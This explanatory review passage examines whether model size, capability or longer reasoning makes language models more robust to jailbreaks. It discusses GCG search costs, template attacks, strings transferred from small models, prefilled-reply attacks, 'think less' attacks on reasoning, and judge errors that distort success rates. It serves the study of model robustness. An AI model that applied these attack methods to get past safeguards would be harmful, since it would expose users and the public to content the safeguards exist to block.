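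### Why larger models cost more to attack

The compute needed for GCG to reach 50% success rises 20-fold between the 0.5B and 7B models. This could mean that the larger model takes more steps to break, or simply that each step costs more. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost of one step as

cost = 131 · 2*N* · *L*_opt + 2*N* · *L*_gen + *J*

*N* is the number of parameters in the target, *L*_opt is the number of tokens in the request plus the added string, and *L*_gen is the number of tokens in the reply. A model uses about 2*N* operations to process a token. At each step GCG tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which the researchers count as three more tests, for a total of 131. *J* is the compute used by the judge, which does not depend on the size of the target.

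Everything except *J* grows in proportion to *N*. For typical lengths in the study (100 tokens for *L*_opt and 250 for *L*_gen), running the target takes about 13 TFLOPs per step at 0.5B and 187 at 7B. This 14-fold rise would happen even if the larger model were no better at refusing.

Including the judge's compute makes the increase per step somewhat smaller. Every attack takes at least one step, so the 20 TFLOPs reported for the 0.5B model leave at most 7 for the judge. If the judge used all 7, a step would take about ten times as much compute at 7B as at 0.5B. Compute per step therefore rises by a factor of between 10 and 14, and the larger model's extra steps account for the remaining factor of between 1.4 and 2.

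The same arithmetic changes the comparison with templates, whose compute rises only 2.8-fold. A template attack involves no search, so the target only has to generate a reply, which takes about 0.25 TFLOPs at 0.5B and 3.5 at 7B. Most of the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for the 0.5B model must therefore come from the judge. If the attacker read the replies instead of using a judge, the compute for the template attack would also rise at least 14-fold. The ASRs are better evidence than the compute figures that size helps more against GCG than against templates.

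### Whether a higher cost counts as robustness

Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models by the work needed to break them, as computer security has long done with other systems. They argue that no model is likely to resist every attack, so developers should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. By this standard, a 20-fold rise in cost is a gain whatever its cause.

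But most of that 20-fold rise has nothing to do with safety. Even without safety training, a 7B model would take about 14 times as much compute to query as a 0.5B one, for legitimate users as well as attackers. Dividing by pretraining compute, as Howe and colleagues did, would remove most of the rise, provided the Qwen models were trained on similar amounts of text.

GCG also takes too little compute to deter many people. A full run on 200 behaviours took between 3 and 10 hours on a single GPU, or at most three minutes per request. Attackers can also use templates, which reached 50% success against the 7B model with about a seventeenth of the compute GCG needed. Increasing the compute GCG needs therefore gives little protection while templates still work.

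Attackers can reduce the compute GCG requires by searching for strings on a small model and then using them on a larger one. Strings that the researchers optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded against Qwen3 8B on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Those rates are far below GCG's rates when it runs directly on the target, but the compute needed for the search no longer depends on the target's size.

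## Later surveys of released models and the dispute over what they show

HarmBench tested models from 2023. Several groups have since compared newer models in much the same way, and most also conclude that size does not reliably predict robustness. Their data are less consistent than that conclusion suggests, and some of the largest differences may come from how the researchers counted successful attacks.

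### Surveys of newer open models

The widest survey, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3B to 235B parameters, on about 22,000 prompts. The prompts came from five datasets, two of which include a total of 56 jailbreak techniques. The researchers then added text that imitates a model starting to reason towards a harmful answer. They put this text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which some services let users write.

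Li and colleagues found no general correlation between model size and attack success rate. Within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families, larger models tended to be less robust. In the Gemma family, the larger model was more robust, but the comparison covered only two models, 12B and 27B.

Each model's summary score is a worst case, because for each dataset it uses whichever form of added text worked best. This was usually text at the start of the reply, which raised the average ASR by 35 to 41 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for text at the end of the message. A size trend in this score therefore mostly reflects how models handle a reply that someone else has begun, and an attacker can't begin the model's reply through an ordinary chat window.

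Training again made a large difference at a fixed size. With the added text at the end of the message, the attack success rate on one dataset was 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 58.6% for the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the reasoning of its R1 model.

The results of a smaller survey depend heavily on how success is defined. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, which found an inconclusive correlation between size and ASR, tested seven models with 250 prompts each. An AI judge sorted the replies into full harm, partial harm, refusal and confusion. Under a simpler rule, any reply of at least 50 characters counted as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase.

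| Model | Size | Full or partial harm | Full harm only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

The published rank correlation of −0.64 uses the first measure. The same calculation on the "full harm only" column gives +0.32, so the direction of the trend depends on whether partly harmful answers count. With seven models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

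The simple rule also made Llama 3.1 look like the least robust of the seven. Its list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made up at least 49 of that model's 102 apparent successes. Nobody had checked the AI judge against human labels. The judge was Phi-4, the largest model in the study, so it also graded its own replies.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effect of model size. The researchers tested ten models with 1B to 7B parameters, including two sizes from each of four families, on 94 prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions.

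| Family | Sizes | ASR, smaller model | ASR, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7B and 4B | 71.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B and 4B | 62.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B and 7B | 34.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B | 30.9% | 0% |

The 0% scores may not reflect robustness, because Jaiswal and colleagues counted an empty reply as safe. They note that Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, which also scored 0%, often returned nothing. In the seven-model survey, by contrast, Mistral 7B had the highest attack success rate.

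The pattern also did not hold in a separate test of 73 jailbreaks. Thirty-six of them worked on Llama 3.2 3B and only seven on the 1B model, although the 1B model also timed out 31 times. Qwen 3 4B completed no runs, so the test provides no evidence that it is robust.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack success rate peaked at a middle size in each of three model families: 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma.

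### Why the surveys cannot be pooled

It would be natural to combine these surveys into one large sample, but their success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when two models face the same judge. If *α* is the true rate of success, the ASR that a judge reports will on average be

expected ASR = TPR · *α* + FPR · (1 − *α*)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. But the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. This matters for size comparisons because small models may produce more garbled or half-relevant replies, which are harder to judge.

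Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger gap between judges. They attacked models by translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They also read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

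Measured robustness also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in HarmBench. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes replies more random, and for 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

These problems equally weaken claims that larger models are more robust to jailbreaks and claims that they aren't. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable, provided the judge is about equally accurate for every model, but researchers rarely report whether it is.

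### From size to capability

Parameter counts are a crude guide to what a model can do, since a recent small model may outperform an older large one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also measured the attacker's capability, which most studies leave out.

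The researchers fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, so that the models would agree to write jailbreaks. They then ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with 29 targets in all, using PAIR and similar attacks. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench behaviours, and the researchers kept the attack success rate of the most successful attack.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted

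logit(ASR) = *k* · [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*

where *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The term in square brackets is the capability gap. Their median values are *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. On that line, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam would succeed about 68% of the time against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equal, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

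This may explain why size hardly affected PAIR's success in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues. Their attacker was as large as their largest target, so it was probably at least as capable as every target. A test with a weak attacker and strong targets might have shown a larger effect of size.

The evidence that capability itself protects a model is weaker. Panfilov and colleagues calculated an R² of 0.83 for the trend after excluding four targets that did not fit it, Llama 3 8B and all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. These models resisted jailbreaks far better than their exam scores would suggest, which the researchers attribute to unusually intensive safety training.

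The more capable targets also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. Panfilov and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose how much, so the study cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety work. It also does not cover GCG or many-shot jailbreaking.

If jailbreak success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, a model becomes easier to break whenever someone releases a more capable attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers, whose capability they treat as fixed, will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast represents human capability with an exam score of 89.8%, which is a poor measure because people can learn from each failed attempt and borrow other people's tricks.

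Human attackers were still very effective in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models acted as agents, with simulated tools and rules to follow, in 44 scenarios such as shopping or handling medical records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, co-sponsored the competition and helped judge it. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour.

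The organisers report "limited correlation" between robustness and size, capability or computation spent on reasoning. They acknowledge a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success rate (ASR), but give more weight to individual comparisons. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different ASRs. GPT-4.5, which they describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust.

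The competition's main evidence on size is the comparison between those two GPT models, because companies rarely publish parameter counts for such models. It therefore provides more evidence about capability than about size. The results are compatible with capability giving a modest average benefit that is often smaller than the differences between individual models.

### The case for treating robustness as a separate problem

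Some researchers conclude that building larger models is not enough to make them robust, and that developers must work on robustness directly. Mazeika and colleagues took their HarmBench results as a reason to study training methods, and developed one.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), co-written by five of the HarmBench researchers, compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper argued more broadly that researchers "should prioritize metrics which are not highly correlated with scale". Its companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, likewise advises researchers to focus on safety problems "that aren't solved with scale".

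Other researchers' citations of the paper leave it less clear whether jailbreaking is one of those problems. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, say Ren and colleagues found that robustness on jailbreak benchmarks falls as pretraining compute rises. Panfilov and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that human-like jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models. Both descriptions could be right if they refer to different benchmarks or measures, but neither is a safe summary of the paper on its own.

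The FAR.AI team's position is more mixed. Zaremba and colleagues quote its 2024 finding that, without training against attacks, larger models are "modestly more robust on most tasks" but "the effect is not reliable". The team also forecasts that scale may eventually favour defenders.

More recently, Li and colleagues observed that later training can undo a model's refusals. They argue that during such training "safety must be treated as an explicit constraint or a core optimization objective".

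### The case for capability and longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI agree with much of this. They write that scaling up pretraining has brought "limited (if any) improvements for adversarial robustness" unless developers also train against attacks. They propose instead to scale inference-time compute, the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. By doing so, they write, "we may be able to unlock the benefits of scale in adversarial contexts".

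They tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort and without extra training against the attacks. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. One of the attacks was a form of many-shot jailbreaking. For an attack of any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

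Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, close to 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues report important exceptions:

- **Ambiguous requests.** When an attacking model could reword harmful requests freely, it soon succeeded at every effort level. The researchers blame unclear rules, because a reworded request may ask for information that the model is allowed to give.
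- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** A "think less" attack persuades the model to cut its reasoning short, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

The first exception matters most here because many jailbreaks reword a harmful request. The researchers did see gains on a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, which suggests that reasoning helps less against an attacker who can adapt.

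Panfilov and colleagues give a different argument that capability protects models. They say smarter models are "better at adhering to safety guidelines and better at reasoning about user intent". They also say that safety training helps, so they are not claiming that capability alone is enough.

### How the two sides answer each other

The best reply to the OpenAI results is that they do not carry over well to harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models of 7B to 32B by forcing them to reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection. QwQ, a 32B model, went from ignoring about 35% of the injected instructions to about 75%, but the prompts had explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions. Longer reasoning hardly changed the refusal rate on plain harmful requests.

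Longer reasoning can also do harm if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a small probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that *L* tokens will do so is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, which approaches 1 as *L* grows. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points as the reasoning got longer.

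The agent competition also supports this side. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and more reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

Zaremba and colleagues have a strong reply, which is that training against attacks requires a developer to know what the attacks will be. HarmBench's own experiment with adversarial training supports this complaint. They compare the current state of jailbreak defence to a game of "whack-a-mole". Longer reasoning requires no such knowledge and also improves the model's other work. Zaremba and colleagues concede that parameter count does not help, so evidence for that does not weaken their proposal.

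Li and colleagues' survey partly supports each side. Its three most robust models can all reason before answering, and the researchers attribute their robustness to the "significant advantage of integrated reasoning and self-reflection mechanisms". Reasoning generally limited the damage when an attacker had written the start of the model's reply.

Without that attack, reasoning before answering often made models more likely to respond harmfully. On one dataset, Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to 7.0% of prompts when it answered immediately and to 21.9% when it reasoned first. Part of the rise comes from counting harmful reasoning as a failure, but the final answers alone were harmful 13.3% of the time.

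*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) could reconcile some of these results with its hypothesis that extra reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. In the experiments, inference-time compute added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and model scale did not explain the pattern. Even light fine-tuning on attacked data should therefore make longer reasoning more effective. If that holds for jailbreaks, the benefit of longer reasoning depends partly on the kind of training that the first side recommends.
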